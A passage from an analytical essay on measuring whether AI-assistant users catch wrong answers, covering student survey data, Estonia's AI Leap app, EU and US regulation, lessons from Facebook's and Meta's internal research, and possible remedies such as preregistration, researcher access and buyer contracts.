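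The report's main statistic comes from ThinkYoung, a think tank that studies young people. In its survey, 79 percent of students had used AI for homework or assignments, but only 47 percent had been shown how. OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, the web page that introduces the report, uses the survey to argue for more support for teachers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI finds gap between students' AI use and school guidance* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not give the survey's dates or sample size.

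PyTorchKR found both in ThinkYoung's own report. The survey, conducted between 14 April and 15 May 2026, covered 5,000 students aged 13 to 19, with 500 from each of ten European countries. Unless ThinkYoung adjusted for population, students in Estonia are heavily overrepresented relative to those in Germany. ThinkYoung also reports that 36 percent of students without guidance from a teacher had AI do their assignments for them, compared with 18 percent of those with guidance. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show whether guidance makes students better at recognising a wrong answer.

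The Estonian learning app, which got a poor satisfaction score, also had a net promoter score of -27.5, meaning that the share of respondents who probably wouldn't recommend it was 27.5 percentage points larger than the share who would warmly recommend it. But only a small share of the app's users answered, and they may have been more annoyed than most users.

OpenAI deserves only limited credit for this candour, because the Estonian foundation had already reported the satisfaction score. The principle that satisfaction is no evidence of learning also suits OpenAI, since it implies that the unpopularity of its app is no evidence of failure. The principle is still correct, but OpenAI would be more convincing if it also applied it to products that people like.

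The app also shows that people may object to a product that makes them do more of the thinking. About 900 students tried it in late 2025, and Apolitical reports that they liked being asked questions instead of getting answers. After the national release, one of the main complaints was that it asked too many questions. Before the app had reached schools, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that the app's developers had found students didn't want to use it. A foundation with a public mission can put up with this for a while, but a company whose users can easily switch to a competitor's chatbot has less room to do so.

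In Estonia, the foundation that runs the programme has also commissioned an outside review. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics spent about five months on a risk assessment, and AI Leap published an overview of the findings. The experts identified 12 risks, including damage to honest assessment and to relationships between students and teachers, and recommended judging the app by whether it serves the goals of Estonian education. They worked from documents and interviews, so they could describe what might go wrong but not how often it does. It is normal for a foundation to commission such a review, but it means that the foundation also decided what the experts were asked.

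### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known law on automation bias, covers only high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants or banks use to assess credit. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

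Neither article requires anyone to test whether those people catch errors. Article 72 requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after sale. A provider could include such a test in its monitoring, but the Act doesn't require it to.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

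Under the Act, a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because a bookkeeper asks it about sales tax. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on the same model, the firm usually has the provider's duties for that tool. For an ordinary chatbot, the main duty to users is to make sure they know they are dealing with a machine. Developers of the most capable models must also assess risks to society as a whole, but no provision requires them to measure their users' judgment.

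American state laws have focused on other dangers. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York has a similar law but does not require the annual report. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A company could comply with all three laws without finding out whether its users recognise a wrong answer.

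Consumer protection law applies more broadly, but it mostly concerns what companies claim. In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low rate of serious errors in its AI summaries for hospitals. The state alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate. Such cases discourage careless claims, but a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safest not to publish any figures.

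Europe's new Product Liability Directive may change this calculation somewhat. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A company that never tested its users would have no results to disclose, whether damaging or helpful to its defence. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so a client who paid a tax penalty because of the bookkeeper's mistake couldn't claim under it.

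### What social media companies did with their research

Social media companies faced a similar choice and have suffered both for publishing and for keeping quiet. In 2014, Facebook researchers and academics published an experiment that had changed the emotional tone of 689,003 people's news feeds for a week. The effects were tiny, but the public was outraged that the company had experimented on people without asking. An AI company that planted errors in the answers it gave users, without their consent, could expect a stronger reaction.

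In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked some of the company's internal research. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that the research relied on their own reports. Both points matter, but the company made them only after the slide had become famous. If it had published the study itself, it could have explained these limits first.

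Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe a more serious case. According to Reuters, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the result. Meta says the method was flawed, while the plaintiffs say the company buried evidence of harm.

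An executive could conclude from this history that a company should publish early, or that it should not do the research. Not doing the research is cheaper in the short run, and critics of leaks and lawsuits worry that companies will make that choice. It is hard to establish whether companies have cut back on research for this reason, because they don't announce the studies they decide against.

The comparison with AI assistants is imperfect. Facebook's researchers studied well-being, mostly by asking people how they felt. Calibration can be measured with questions that have right answers, such as tax questions, so an AI company would find it harder to dismiss a bad result as a matter of opinion. Many of an AI company's customers also pay it to be correct, unlike Facebook's users.

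Outsiders can also study an assistant more easily than a news feed. Nobody outside Facebook could reproduce what a million people saw on a given day, but Jones and colleagues needed only access to a model and some willing students. An assistant may be more worrying than a feed, though. Li and colleagues hypothesize that it could influence users more strongly, because a feed mostly selects and orders existing posts, while an assistant can write a new argument in reply to a user's own objection. They say this needs testing, and they warn against assuming that the two technologies have the same effects.

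### Which remedies could work?

Outside researchers can recruit and test their own panel, but without the company's help they can't keep an old version of the assistant available for a year, randomly vary what people see in the product, or always tell which version answered a question. Giving them access would help with these parts of the study. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines. This right would cover an AI assistant only if the European Commission designated the assistant, or a search service inside it, as such a platform or search engine. Even then, the right wouldn't help if the company had never collected the data.

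Meta's partnership with academics on the 2020 American election is probably the best precedent for a joint study. The academics registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' conclusions, while Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research trustworthy. But in *Independence by Permission* (2023), he advised against using it as a model, because the academics had to rely on Meta to tell them what data it had. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made temporary changes to its news feed during the study, which complicated the comparison. An AI company that updated its model during a panel study would create the same problem.

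Preregistration, in which a company publishes its rules for "better" and "worse" before collecting data, is cheaper and needs no new law. The company can still withhold the results, but people will at least know they exist. American law requires researchers to post the results of many clinical trials, usually within a year, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41 percent of trials met the deadline, so a legal duty to report evidently needs enforcement.

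AI companies already pay outsiders to test their models. OpenAI describes these testers as a protection against self-confirmation and has published some of the confidentiality and publication terms they work under. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers guidance for testing what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. The company could extend outside testing to its models' effects on users. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* announced a network called the Learning Lab, which will work with independent researchers to develop common measures of learning. Questions about how sure students are of their answers would fit well among those measures.

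The independence of such work depends largely on the contract. A company may legitimately want to remove private data and trade secrets before publication. But if it can also delay a paper indefinitely or withdraw access after an unwelcome result, it has a veto in practice. A fixed period for comments, after which the researchers may publish even if the company objects, would avoid this.

Required reporting is the only one of these remedies that addresses rivals that don't measure. If every large company had to publish the same figures, none would look bad just for measuring. California already requires chatbot companies to report crisis referrals, so a legislature can demand figures from them, but calibration is much harder to standardise than a count of referrals. A regulator that ranked companies by the share of wrong answers their users accept could penalise the best model, because its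 remaining errors may be the hardest to spot. Companies would also choose easy questions if the law let them.

It would make more sense to start with large buyers. A government buying an assistant for 20,000 students, or a hospital group buying one for its doctors, can write a test into the contract, choose the questions and keep the right to publish the results. A supplier that refuses loses the sale to a competitor that agrees, whereas normally the company that measures is the one at a disadvantage.
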